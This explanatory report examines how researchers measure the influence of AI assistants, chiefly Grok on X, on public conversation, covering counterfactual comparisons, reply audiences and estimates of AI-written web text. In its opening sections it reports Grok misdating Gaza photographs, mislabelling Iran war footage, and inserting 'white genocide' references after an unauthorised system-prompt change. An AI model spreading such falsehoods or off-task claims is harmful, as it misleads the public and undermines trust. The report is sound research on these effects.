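# Measuring How Much Deployed AI Assistants Shape Public Conversation

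## What influence on public conversation means and what platform data records

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the public has come to use them for answers and drafts, and some of what they produce ends up in people's conversations on social media, in forums and on podcasts. Researchers, platforms and the companies that build assistants all have reasons to ask how much a particular assistant changes those conversations. The most accessible evidence is platform data, the records a platform keeps or releases, such as posts, replies, reposts, view counts, accounts and times. This data is plentiful, but it covers only what people and assistants did. Influence also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no platform can log.

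A thread on X illustrates the gap. In late July 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of an emaciated child in Gaza in response to the Israeli prime minister's statement that there was no starvation there. A user replied, tagging @grok to ask what year the images were from. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when a user tags it (an invocation). It wrongly said the pictures were taken in a hospital in Yemen in 2016. An Associated Press photographer had taken them in Gaza City on 23 July 2025. According to *Fact check* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW's verification desk, users then flooded the thread with Grok's answer. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, also found the claim on Facebook.

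The thread establishes that a user asked a question, Grok answered wrongly, and people repeated the claim. Grok may well have changed the conversation, but confirming that would require knowing how many of the people repeating the claim had read its reply, how many would have dismissed the photographs anyway, and whether another user would have supplied a false origin if Grok had not. During the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, Grok misidentified footage from a bombed girls' school in Minab as the aftermath of a 2021 attack in Kabul. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, notes that some X users were then promoting the idea that the strike had never happened, and that Grok's answers appeared to reflect misinformation circulating on the platform. In that case, the conversation may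 have influenced Grok's answer before the answer had any influence on the conversation.

### Three routes into the conversation

An assistant can influence public conversation through its own public replies, posts people publish with its help, and private chats that change what people later say.

Public replies leave the most complete record. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, sampled 41,735 interactions with Grok through X's official data interface. For each interaction, they could retrieve the reply, the post that called Grok, the post it concerned and the post that began the thread, along with counts of views, likes, replies and reposts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used the same kind of record to collect 47,899 requests for Grok to check whether a post was true, all from January and February 2026.

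The public record is incomplete. When Mei and colleagues went back for Grok's replies after 48 hours, they could recover only 85% of them because users had deleted posts in the meantime. A view count gives the number of times X showed a reply, but not who read it or whether they believed it. Wack and Warren state that they did not observe whether users accepted Grok's answers. X also offers a button that opens a private Grok explanation of any post, which leaves nothing in the thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Asking Grok* that most assistants on social platforms, such as Meta AI on Instagram, answer users one to one. Public replies are the best-documented route of influence, but they are well documented mainly for Grok on X.

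Assisted posts are harder to identify. When a person has an assistant write or polish a comment and publishes it under their own name, the platform stores an ordinary post by an ordinary account, and the only trace of the assistant is in the wording. A detector, a classifier that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, can detect some of these traces. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10%. This kind of figure estimates how common AI-written text is across many pages, but it doesn't show which assistant a given author used or what the author would have written alone. If the author would have made the same argument in clumsier prose, the assistant has changed the conversation little.

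Private chats with an assistant leave no trace on the platform. The company that runs the assistant holds the chat logs, the platform holds the user's later posts, and the released data doesn't link the two. Private chat is also how most people use assistants. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. It also found that 42% search for information with them and 13% get news from them. A University of Oxford summary of the Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report, which covers 48 markets, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7%.

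ChatGPT reaches 44% of US adults and Grok 8%, according to Pew. Grok has the richest public record of any assistant but relatively few users, so a ranking of assistants by their visible activity on X would be a poor guide to which of them most affects what Americans say in public.

### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

Take some measurable feature of a conversation and call it *Y*. For the Sanders thread, *Y* might be the share of replies asserting that the photographs are not from Gaza. Write *Y*(1) for its value with the assistant present and *Y*(0) for its value in the same thread, with the same people, had the assistant been absent. The assistant's influence on that feature is

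*Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is how the thread would have run without Grok. Suppose that 40 of every 100 replies carried the false claim (the numbers are invented). Grok's influence is 30 percentage points if 10 would have carried it without Grok and 2 points if 38 would have, but the platform data is identical in both cases.

Because *Y*(0) is missing for every thread, researchers find or build a stand-in for it and estimate averages over many threads, users or months. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* for "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT overused. They counted the podcast episodes containing the word each month, including only unscripted talk to rule out people reading a chatbot's text aloud. To estimate how often "delve" would have appeared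 without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had moved in step with it before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, around the time people began to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing.

The same team also ran a randomized experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Afterwards, describing new pictures aloud with no chatbot present, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Together, the two results make a good case that private chats alter public speech. Both concern word choice, though, which is unusually easy to trace to chatbots. An opinion picked up from a chatbot has no marker like "delve" to identify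 its source.

### Compared with what?

Writing *Y*(0) for "no assistant" selects one of several possible alternatives for comparison. The general form is *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*b*), where *a* is the actual situation and *b* is a stated alternative. The same reply can have a large influence or almost none, depending on the alternative chosen.

If no assistant had been available, the user who tagged Grok might have asked other people, waited for a correction, or let the matter drop. The main organised source of corrections on X is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Removing Grok would therefore have left most of those posts with no formal check, unless its absence had led volunteers to write more notes.

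The difference an assistant makes may be smaller if users would otherwise have asked another one. On X, Perplexity has also answered users who tag it, as Grok does. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two assistants between February and September 2025. A user without access to one could have asked the other, in which case only the differences between their answers would matter.

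A search engine is a third candidate for the baseline. DW used a reverse image search to trace another Gaza photograph, which Grok had wrongly placed in Iraq, to the agency's original. A user who did the same would have learned where it was taken. But search is no longer free of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results.

The last alternative is the same assistant behaving differently, and it is the one its developer can bring about. In May 2025 Grok began inserting references to "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives before any user's message. Neither the platform nor its users had changed. In the Sanders thread, comparing the wrong answer with a correct one would separate the effect of the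 error from the effect of having an assistant in the thread at all. A government weighing a ban needs the comparison with no assistant, but that comparison is of little use to a company choosing between two prompts.

An early experiment shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a randomised test in which people judged political headlines with or without a fact-check from a language model. The model, now several generations old, correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. Yet compared with no fact-check, its verdicts did not, on average, significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did improve it, so people did worse with the model than with a human fact-checker.

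### What might change

*Y* can stand for the topics people raise, the positions they state, their tone, the accuracy of their claims, their vocabulary, or who takes part. An assistant may change one of these without changing the others. Platform data records the positions people state, not what they believe. Someone may repeat Grok's answer to win an argument without believing it, or believe it and post nothing.

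Who takes part is the easiest of these to overlook, because the evidence is an absence of posts. People who ask a chatbot their questions may stop asking each other. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates that posting on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell 15.6% after ChatGPT's release relative to four comparison sites. On Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities, found a 5.1% rise, and ruled out any decline larger than 3.4%. They then reran the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because trends in different kinds of community had been diverging for years. This is a serious warning about before-and-after comparisons, but it doesn't refute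 the Stack Overflow result, which concerns another site and a kind of question that chatbots handle especially well.

### What can pass for influence, or hide it

The drift on Reddit is an example of confounding. A confounder affects both the assistant's presence and the outcome, so its effects can look like the assistant's influence. News events often do this. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the strikes on Iran, RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on X, up from a daily average of 1.27 million. Arguments over war footage presumably rose as well, and the war would explain why the two increased together.

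Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected. Wack and Warren cite a finding by Renault and colleagues that users who asked Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican, while Perplexity's leaned Democratic. If the followers of frequent Grok users come to voice the same opinions as Grok's answers, the answers may have spread from user to follower, or the followers may have held those opinions all along and chosen accounts they agreed with.

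Exposure is the moment when a platform shows someone a piece of content. Interference occurs when one person's exposure affects other people's outcomes. Most of the people who repeated the Yemen claim may never have prompted Grok, and a Facebook user could have picked up the claim without opening X. A study comparing people who saw Grok's reply with people who did not would find the claim in both groups and so understate the reply's influence.

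Recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the posts in each user's feed, make it harder to isolate the effect of an AI assistant's reply. Suppose a Grok reply provokes a dozen angry responses, and the system treats that activity as a sign of interest and shows the thread to thousands more people. The reply and the ranking rule both contribute to what follows, and under another rule the same reply might have reached few people. Sometimes the system promotes a thread before Grok replies, which brings in both more comments and more people likely to tag Grok.

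### An assistant that replies only when called

Users decide where Grok appears on X, which makes confounding close to unavoidable. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of invocations were replies inside existing threads. In Mei and colleagues' sample, users invoked Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, and invocations deep in a thread involved more fact-checking and debate than those that opened one. In *@GROKSET*, a collection of 182,707 threads involving Grok, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) describe users bringing it in as an arbiter in polarised arguments over elections, wars and vaccines.

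Threads with Grok in them will therefore look more quarrelsome than threads without, even if its replies have no effect. Corrections are hard to attribute to Grok for the same reason. Among posts in Wack and Warren's data that had a Community Note, the median first note came half an hour after the first request to Grok, but the note came first in 45.5% of cases. This timing doesn't show that requests prompted notes, because volunteers and Grok's callers were reacting to the same posts in the same hours. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of calls under a post and later requests for notes, and they say they cannot tell from their data whether Grok affects the likelihood or timing of corrections.

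A fair comparison would need threads that were equally heated when someone called on Grok, some with a reply and some without. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to only about 62% of calls. The unanswered calls could provide the comparison, though they may differ from the answered ones. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times, so a missing reply can reflect who asked and how busy the platform was.

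Measures based on platform data describe four different things about an assistant: how much of it is present in a conversation, either as replies that people see or as text that it wrote; its position among the people talking; what happens after it appears; and what difference it made compared with a stated alternative.

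## Counting who sees and answers an assistant's public replies

An assistant's public reply can only affect people who see it, so audience size is a sensible place to start. Four measures describe the audience and its reactions, but outsiders can calculate only some of them.

A post's impressions, which X calls views, are the number of times the platform showed it. An assistant's total is *V* = Σ*v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is the number of impressions for reply *i* and the sum covers all its replies. Anyone with access to the public counts can total them for the replies they have collected.

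Unique reach is the number of different people the platform showed at least one of the replies to. If ten people see one Grok reply in each of five threads, the replies have 50 impressions and a reach of 10. Calculating reach requires a log of which account saw which post, and only the platform keeps one.

The assistant's share of all views is its impressions divided by the total impressions of every post in the same conversation, on the same topic or on the same platform. A researcher can approximate it for one thread by retrieving all the posts in it, but would need the company's figure for total impressions to calculate it for all of X.

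Engagement rate is the number of visible reactions divided by impressions, and outsiders can calculate it from public counts. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the average Grok reply had 147 views and 0.78 likes, or about five likes per thousand views.

### The audience for a typical reply

Three research teams have published audience or engagement figures for Grok, using quite different samples.

| | Mei and colleagues | Bobek and colleagues | Migliarini and colleagues |
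|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 15 August to 17 November | 7 March to 28 May | March to early October |
| Source | X's official data interface | X's official data interface | A commercial data service |
| Sample | 41,735 interactions, English only | 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply, any language | 182,707 threads containing Grok |
| Result per Grok reply | Median 20 views, mean 0.78 likes | Median 44 views, median 0 likes | Mean 38.8 likes |

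Mei and colleagues sampled 500 Grok replies a day, spread over the hours in proportion to Grok's usual traffic, and checked the view counts again 48 hours later. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer. Three quarters had no likes, 57% had no replies and 95% had no reposts. Bobek and colleagues searched for Grok's replies minute by minute over nearly three months, and their median reply also had no likes, replies or reposts. The median view counts in the two studies differ by a factor of two, which is unsurprising given the different months and languages. In both studies, a typical reply had a few dozen views, some of which may be repeat views by the same person.

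Grok's replies get few views largely because of where and when people call on it. The posts that began the threads in Mei and colleagues' sample had a median of 39,304 views, roughly 2,000 times the median for Grok's replies. Users usually tag Grok hours after the first post, often several replies down, and by then most readers have probably left the thread. The users who tag it also tend to have few followers; half had 184 or fewer. A human reply in the same position might get no more views, so low view counts alone don't show that readers avoid AI answers.

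Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users invoked Grok only once, and describe its adoption as widespread but shallow. A sample of replies will overstate the share of one-time users. If every user had called Grok ten times and the sample caught one call in 20 (both numbers are invented), 79% of the users in the sample would appear exactly once. The published figure is therefore compatible with a good deal of repeat use. Finding the true share would require each user's full history of calls.

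### Likes and replies compared with those for people

Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok's posts with human posts in the same threads. They left out the post that began each thread because it usually attracts far more attention than the replies. The remaining human posts averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies, against 38.8 likes and 2.55 replies for Grok's. The difference in reposts was small (4.00 against 3.74), and users quoted Grok's posts slightly more often than human posts.

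Because a reply in a viral thread has a much bigger potential audience than one in a quiet thread, they also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each thread its own baseline:

log(*y* + 1) = β₀ + β₁*G* + *u* + ε

Here *y* is a post's number of likes or replies, *G* is 1 if Grok wrote the post and 0 if a person did, *u* is the thread's baseline and ε is the remaining variation. Migliarini and colleagues report that Grok gets 8.3% fewer likes than people in the same conversation (β₁ was −0.087, and e^−0.087 is about 0.917). For replies, β₁ was −0.470, which means 37.5% fewer.

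The gap in likes is very small. The 8.3% applies to *y* + 1, not *y*, so for a post that would otherwise have no likes or one, it amounts to a fraction of a like. Migliarini and colleagues also compared all human posts with all Grok posts, ignoring threads, and found the two distributions of likes almost indistinguishable. For a human post and a Grok post drawn at random, the probability that the human post has more likes differs from the probability that the Grok post does by only about 0.6 percentage points.

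The gap in replies is larger, but the way the team assembled the threads may have produced much of it. They started from a Grok reply and worked upward, collecting the post it answered, then the post above that, and so on. Every human post collected this way must have at least one reply, often Grok's, while the Grok reply at the bottom of the chain may have none. In the model, going from no replies to one adds log 2 − log 1, or 0.69, which is more than the entire estimated gap of 0.47. Human posts would therefore appear to attract more discussion even if readers responded to people and Grok in the same way.

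A better test would compare Grok's reply to a post with human replies to the same post, and count only the responses people wrote to each reply. Until someone runs this test, the evidence only weakly supports Migliarini and colleagues' view that the audience on X treats Grok as a "low-status utility".

### Why the averages disagree

The median Grok reply has no likes in two studies, while the mean in another is 38.8 likes. The figures differ partly because likes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most posts get none or almost none and a few get thousands. Those few posts raise the mean a great deal but leave the median at zero.

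This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mei and colleagues also calculated a mean, and theirs was 0.78. The two means are for the same quantity and the same assistant in overlapping months, but they differ by a factor of 50, so the studies must have captured different kinds of reply.

The most likely reason is how the studies selected threads. Mei and colleagues retrieved replies just after Grok posted them, when their like counts were still close to zero, so a reply's later popularity could not affect its chance of entering the sample. Migliarini and colleagues searched for threads through a commercial service and kept the Grok posts they found along each chain, which gives long, busy threads more weight. They acknowledge that their method may favour high-activity or controversial topics. If the service also tended to return popular posts first, this bias would be stronger.

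Timing probably matters less. Mei and colleagues took their counts at 48 hours, whereas Migliarini and colleagues describe no fixed interval, so some of their posts may have had weeks to collect likes. But if most of the attention on a thread has passed before Grok replies, a few more weeks are unlikely to multiply its reply's likes by 50.

Deleted posts are also an implausible explanation for the gap. The 15% of replies that Mei and colleagues could not recover would have needed to average about 250 likes for the full sample to average 38.8.

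Mei and colleagues' figures are the better guide to how much attention an ordinary Grok reply gets. Migliarini and colleagues' averages describe the busier threads, where Grok may have the most opportunity to affect a conversation.

### From a typical reply to total views

Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts on X that tagged Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Grok usually answers 62% of the posts that tag it, so it would have written about 4.4 million replies.

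Total views can't be calculated by multiplying the 4.4 million replies by their median of 20 views, which would give 88 million. The median implies that half of the replies, 2.2 million, had at most 20 views each, and so at most 44 million together. The other 2.2 million had at least 20 each, and so at least 44 million together, but the median sets no upper limit on their total.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 replies, 99 have 20 views each and one has 12,720. The median is 20 and the mean is 147, the same as in Mei and colleagues' sample, and a single reply accounts for 87% of all views. If that reply had 112,720 views instead, the mean would rise to 1,147 and the median would still be 20.

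Total views equal the number of replies multiplied by the mean views per reply. For the August week, 4.4 million × 147 gives roughly 650 million views, of which the less-viewed half of the replies supplied at most 7%. Most of Grok's exposure therefore comes from replies viewed far more often than the typical one. A median conceals cases like the reply in the Sanders thread, which other users repeated widely.

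The estimate of 650 million is fragile for the same reason. Mei and colleagues calculated their mean from 35,375 replies. If one of those replies had drawn 5 million more views, the mean and the estimated total would both have roughly doubled. A random sample of this size can easily miss the few replies that add most to the total. Researchers who want a total would do better to collect the most-viewed replies separately and sample only the rest, or to get the sum from X.

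The calculation also applies a mean from English replies to all languages, and the week was unusual. Use of Grok rose sharply between 27 August and 1 September, around the time the Grok account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views. Over the full three months, users tagged Grok an average of 23,194 times an hour, or about 3.9 million times a week. The video would also inflate any estimate of reply views based on the account's total, because it wasn't a reply but had as many views as about 530,000 average replies.

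### How often people ask

Requests are easier to count than views, and they show how much people want an assistant's answers but not how many others read them. The largest published count is the 1.67 million English-language requests in *@Grok Is This True?*. Those requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, which implies about 22 million interactions between February and September 2025.

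Even this count differs between versions of the paper. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported a total of almost 1.4 million from one version, and Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275. The share of requests that concern fact-checking varies more. Bobek and colleagues put verification at 17.8% of prompts, and Mei and colleagues put fact-checking at 21.7% of interactions, allowing each interaction more than one label. Both used a language model to sort exchanges by purpose, and the results depend on how each study separates checking a claim from asking for information.

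Many requests for a fact-check are also insincere. People now use "@grok is this true?" to mock posts. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the intent behind each query in their data, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. But *@Grok Is This True?* excluded only about 5% of answers for humour. An evaluation that treated every request as sincere would overstate how much people rely on the assistant.

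Use of Grok seems to have grown since these studies began. Wack and Warren's queries were a 10% sample of requests containing a few English phrases, such as "is this true" and "is this correct", so users made about 479,000 such requests in January and February 2026, or 8,000 a day. Indicator reported 447,083 similar requests to Grok from March to September 2025, a little over 2,000 a day. The two sets of phrases are not identical, so the apparent fourfold rise is only a rough indication. RTÉ's figure for early 2026 also suggests growth. It averaged 1.27 million mentions of Grok a day, or about 8.9 million a week, more than twice the average that Mei and colleagues found in autumn 2025, though some mentions may have been posts about Grok rather than calls to it.

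Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, writes that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a fact-check every day, and introduces a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests in English. Such a tracker helps measure exposure because requests are often concentrated under the same posts. A reader who scrolls through a thread with 500 Grok replies is likely to see at least one, even if each reply has only a handful of views. Exposure per thread can therefore be much higher than the median reply's view count, and is arguably the more useful measure when the replies all give the same verdict.

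### Grok's reach in 2026

SpaceX, which now owns both X and Grok, reported in its filing to sell shares to the public that the two together had about 550 million monthly users as of March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, or around 21% as calculated by Social Media Today, a trade publication.

The 117 million figure doesn't measure how many people see Grok's public replies. It may include people who only talk to Grok in private and leave out people who read its answers to other people's questions but never ask their own. The number of people who see at least one public Grok reply in a month could be higher or lower than that, and X could calculate it from its logs.

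The same filing gives about 350 million posts a day on X. In autumn 2025 Grok posted an average of 13,088 replies an hour in its own name, or 314,000 a day, which is about one in every 1,100 posts. This estimate is rough because the two figures are from different dates and, as Social Media Today points out, it isn't clear how the 350 million breaks down. In 2023 X reported 500 million posts a day, of which 300 million were quotes and reposts. If the 350 million includes a similar proportion, Grok's share of original posts and replies would be more than twice as large. Estimating Grok's share of views would require X's total views.

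There is less evidence about other assistants. *@Grok Is This True?* includes requests to Perplexity, but the three audience studies are about Grok. Bobek and colleagues removed replies from Perplexity's account before their analysis. Comparing Grok and Perplexity would be valuable because both answer in the same threads under the same ranking system, so differences in their audiences would be easier to interpret than differences between platforms.

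### Audiences the counts leave out

When someone posts a screenshot of a Grok answer, X credits the views to that person's post, so an answer with 20 views of its own can reach a million people. Mei and colleagues also saw users quoting Grok's earlier posts to support a point instead of calling on it again. Researchers can find some of these copies by searching for distinctive phrases from a reply, but images are harder to search, and copies on other platforms, such as the false Gaza claim on Facebook, are harder still to find.

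Private explanations are missing as well. Everyone who sees a post can press the explanation button, including the tens of thousands who never scroll down to the replies. If 1% of the people who account for a typical opening post's 39,304 views pressed it, several hundred people might read a private explanation, compared with a few dozen who saw the public one. The 1% is invented, and the real figure is in the company's logs. Grok's main effect on conversations on X could easily come through this button.

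Public replies may also change the minds of readers who do nothing visible. Grok's replies get about five likes per thousand views, so almost everyone who sees one leaves no sign of what they thought of it. Such effects are plausible, since the survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* found that reading an assistant's fact-checks shifted people's beliefs.

Visible reactions can also overstate how many people a reply persuaded. Mei and colleagues classified 13.5% of interactions as debates with Grok and 7.9% as criticism of it, and each angry response adds to the reply count of the post it answers. A reply that 50 people attacked would score higher on engagement than one that 50 people read and believed without responding.

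## Estimating how much public text assistants wrote

When people post text they drafted with an assistant as their own, researchers can recognise it only by its wording. They can run a detector on each document, or estimate the AI share of a whole collection from how often certain words occur in it.

### Classifying documents one at a time

A detector gives each text a score. The researcher sets a threshold, flags every text that scores above it, and divides the number of flagged texts by the total.

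Only some detectors need labelled examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on examples that included Medium, Quora and Reddit posts from before 2022 and versions of such posts that language models had polished. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, used Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no labelled examples. It uses a small language model to calculate how probable a text's wording is, then compares that with the probability of slightly altered versions. AI models favour probable words, so altering their text usually makes it less probable, while altering human text makes less difference.

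The choice of threshold can affect an estimate as much as the choice of detector. La Cava and colleagues set their threshold at 0.99 out of 1 to avoid false alarms, and report that lowering it to 0.95 would double their estimate.

### Correcting for detector errors

A detector flags some human texts and misses some AI texts. Let *d* be its detection rate, the share of AI texts it flags, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it flags. If the true AI share is *s*, the observed share of flagged texts is

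*p* = *sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*,

which rearranges to

*s* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Running a detector on old text gives an estimate of *f*, because assistants can have written almost none of that text. Bestvater and colleagues ran their detector on webpages collected from January 2021 onwards, and it flagged about 1% of those from before ChatGPT's release. If *f* is 1% and *d* is assumed to be 90%, an observed share of 10% gives a corrected share of 9/89, or 10.1%, because the false positives and the missed AI pages almost cancel out. An observed share of 2% gives a corrected share of 1/89, or 1.1%, because about half of the flagged pages are false positives.

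Low estimates are also sensitive to small errors in *f*. For an observed 2%, the corrected figure would be 1.7% if *f* were 0.5% instead of 1%, and 0.6% if *f* were 1.5%. For an observed 10%, the corrected figure would be 10.6% or 9.6%, a much smaller change relative to its size.

The false-positive rate, *f*, has to come from the same kind of text as the sample being measured. Sun and colleagues measured a rate of 1.70% on older Reddit comments, but their detector flagged only 1.31% of comments from the start of 2022, for which the formula gives a negative share. In July 2024 it flagged 2.45%. With a detection rate of 90%, the true share that month would be 0.8% if *f* is 1.70% and 1.3% if *f* is 1.31%. Their figure for Medium in October 2024 rises from 37% to 40% with either value.

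The detection rate is harder to estimate, since nobody has a large set of real posts known to be AI-written. Researchers usually measure it on AI text they generated themselves, which may be easier to recognise than a draft that someone edited before posting. If the true detection rate were 50%, an observed share of 10% would mean that AI wrote or edited 18% of the pages.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

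The alternative method makes no decision about any single document. The researcher picks words that assistants use more often than people do, measures their rate *h* in human text, usually from before ChatGPT, and measures their rate *a* in text that assistants produce for the same kind of task. If the collection contains a share *s* of AI text, the words should appear in it at the rate *q* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*, so

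*s* = (*q* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*).

This is the same correction formula, with word rates in place of detector rates. Researchers use many words and choose the share of assistant-written text that best fits all their rates. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) applied this approach to peer reviews for machine-learning conferences, and La Cava and colleagues cite estimates of 6% to 17% for such reviews.

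Word counts can be used to estimate how much text AI wrote, but the estimate depends on how often assistants are assumed to use the words. In Pew's data, Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", in pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. If 12 is the human rate and assistants use these words 50 times per 10,000 (an invented figure), the AI share in 2026 is 14/38, or 37%. If assistants use them 80 times (also invented), the share is 21%.

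The estimated trend also depends on which features of AI writing are counted. Nearly all of the rise in AI vocabulary came before the middle of 2024, and the rate has barely changed since. Over the same two years, em dashes, another habit of AI models, rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. An estimate based on vocabulary would show almost no growth in AI writing since early 2024, while one based on em dashes would show a great deal. The models' style probably changed. People may also pick up words from assistants, as the podcast study of "delve" suggests, in which case the method will count some human writing as AI.

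Estimating from word frequencies has an advantage with short posts, because the method pools evidence from thousands of texts that are individually too short to classify. But it can't identify which posts an assistant wrote, so nobody can look up how many views those posts had.

### Four estimates of different things

Pew's 10% figure comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead sampled pages from the Internet Archive, taking one page per website in the month the Archive first saved it. They ran a commercial detector from Pangram on the longest paragraph of each page.

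Pangram's chief executive published the company's own estimate in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), which reports on 1,002,627 posts that volunteers scrolled past with the company's browser extension running. La Cava and colleagues examined comments in 51 large Reddit communities.

| | Text sampled | Text left out | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
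| Bestvater and colleagues | English webpages collected in July 2026 | Most pages behind a login or paywall | 10% of all pages; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English websites newly archived between August 2022 and May 2025 | Pages without a paragraph of 100 words | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Spero | Posts that volunteers scrolled past on five platforms, April to June 2026 | Posts of 50 words or fewer | 13.8% |
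| La Cava and colleagues | Comments in 51 subreddits, 2022 to 2024 | Comments under 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words | Marginal overall; monthly peaks of up to 9% |

Pew's two figures differ because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Only 10% to 15% of the sampled pages had a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset, so the 35% figure applies to dated pages and may not hold for new pages in general.

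Dolezal and colleagues also estimated 35%, but the match is weaker support for Pew's estimate than it looks. Their figure covers websites that were new in mid-2025, whereas Pew's covers everything published between ChatGPT's release and July 2026. Both teams and Spero also used Pangram detectors, so any bias those detectors share would affect three of the four estimates.

The highest peak in the Reddit study, 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023, is doubtful because the detector had been flagging comments there since before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found that these early comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and suggest that primitive text generators wrote them. False positives seem at least as likely, because repetitive text is predictable whoever writes it. The peaks of 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience, both in July 2023, are more convincing.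 In r/politics the share never exceeded 1.28%.

Pangram's average of 13.8% depends on how much time its volunteers spent on each platform. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, 30% of LinkedIn posts of up to 250 words were fully AI-generated, as were 41% of longer ones. On Reddit, the rates were 3% and 13%. Reddit supplied 37% of the scanned posts and LinkedIn about a third, so the average would have been much lower if the volunteers had used LinkedIn less.

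Pangram sells AI detection and benefits if people believe AI text is everywhere. Its false-positive rate of 0.01% is the company's own figure, as PPC Land points out. That figure has some outside support. Bestvater and colleagues ran a commercial Pangram model on part of their sample, and it flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT.

The detector from GPTZero, a rival of Pangram, gives a similar ranking of platforms. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's browser extension flagged 18% of the posts it scanned between July and October 2026. The rate was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit. GPTZero has the same commercial interest as Pangram, and its marketing can overstate how much its figures cover. On the page for its *AI Vision*, the company announced that 14.4% "of the internet" was AI, but the figure was a share of the roughly 3 million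 texts it had scanned.

### Text supplied and text seen

The web studies measure supply, the share of existing texts that AI wrote. A page that nobody visits counts as much as one with a million readers. To measure exposure instead, researchers can extend the share of views from one assistant's replies to all AI-written text:

exposure share = Σ*v*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the number of views of text *i*, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if AI wrote it and 0 if a person did. As an invented example, suppose that AI wrote 35 of 100 pages, and that each AI page has 10 views while each human page has 100. AI then accounts for 35% of the supply and about 5% of the views.

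Pangram's data comes closer to measuring exposure because it includes only posts that a volunteer scrolled past. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* argues that this makes it more useful than earlier estimates, which left open the possibility that nobody was reading the AI text. But Pangram counted each post once, however many volunteers saw it, so 13.8% is a share of distinct posts, not of views.

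The volunteers may not be typical either. Spero told 404 Media that the figure is probably a "lower bound", because people who install a detector are more likely to mute accounts that post AI text. The figure could also be too high, since people whose feeds are full of AI text have the most reason to install a detector.

Likes and votes roughly indicate whether AI text attracts more or less attention than human text, and the results differ by platform. On Medium, Sun and colleagues found that articles their detector flagged averaged 69 likes, against 128 for the rest. If AI wrote 37% of the articles, it would have received about 24% of the likes. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues compared comments within the same subreddit and month. They found no consistent difference in votes in 76 of 102 comparisons, and the flagged comments did better in 25 of the other 26. Seven of those 26 were in r/teenagers,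 where the detector is least reliable.

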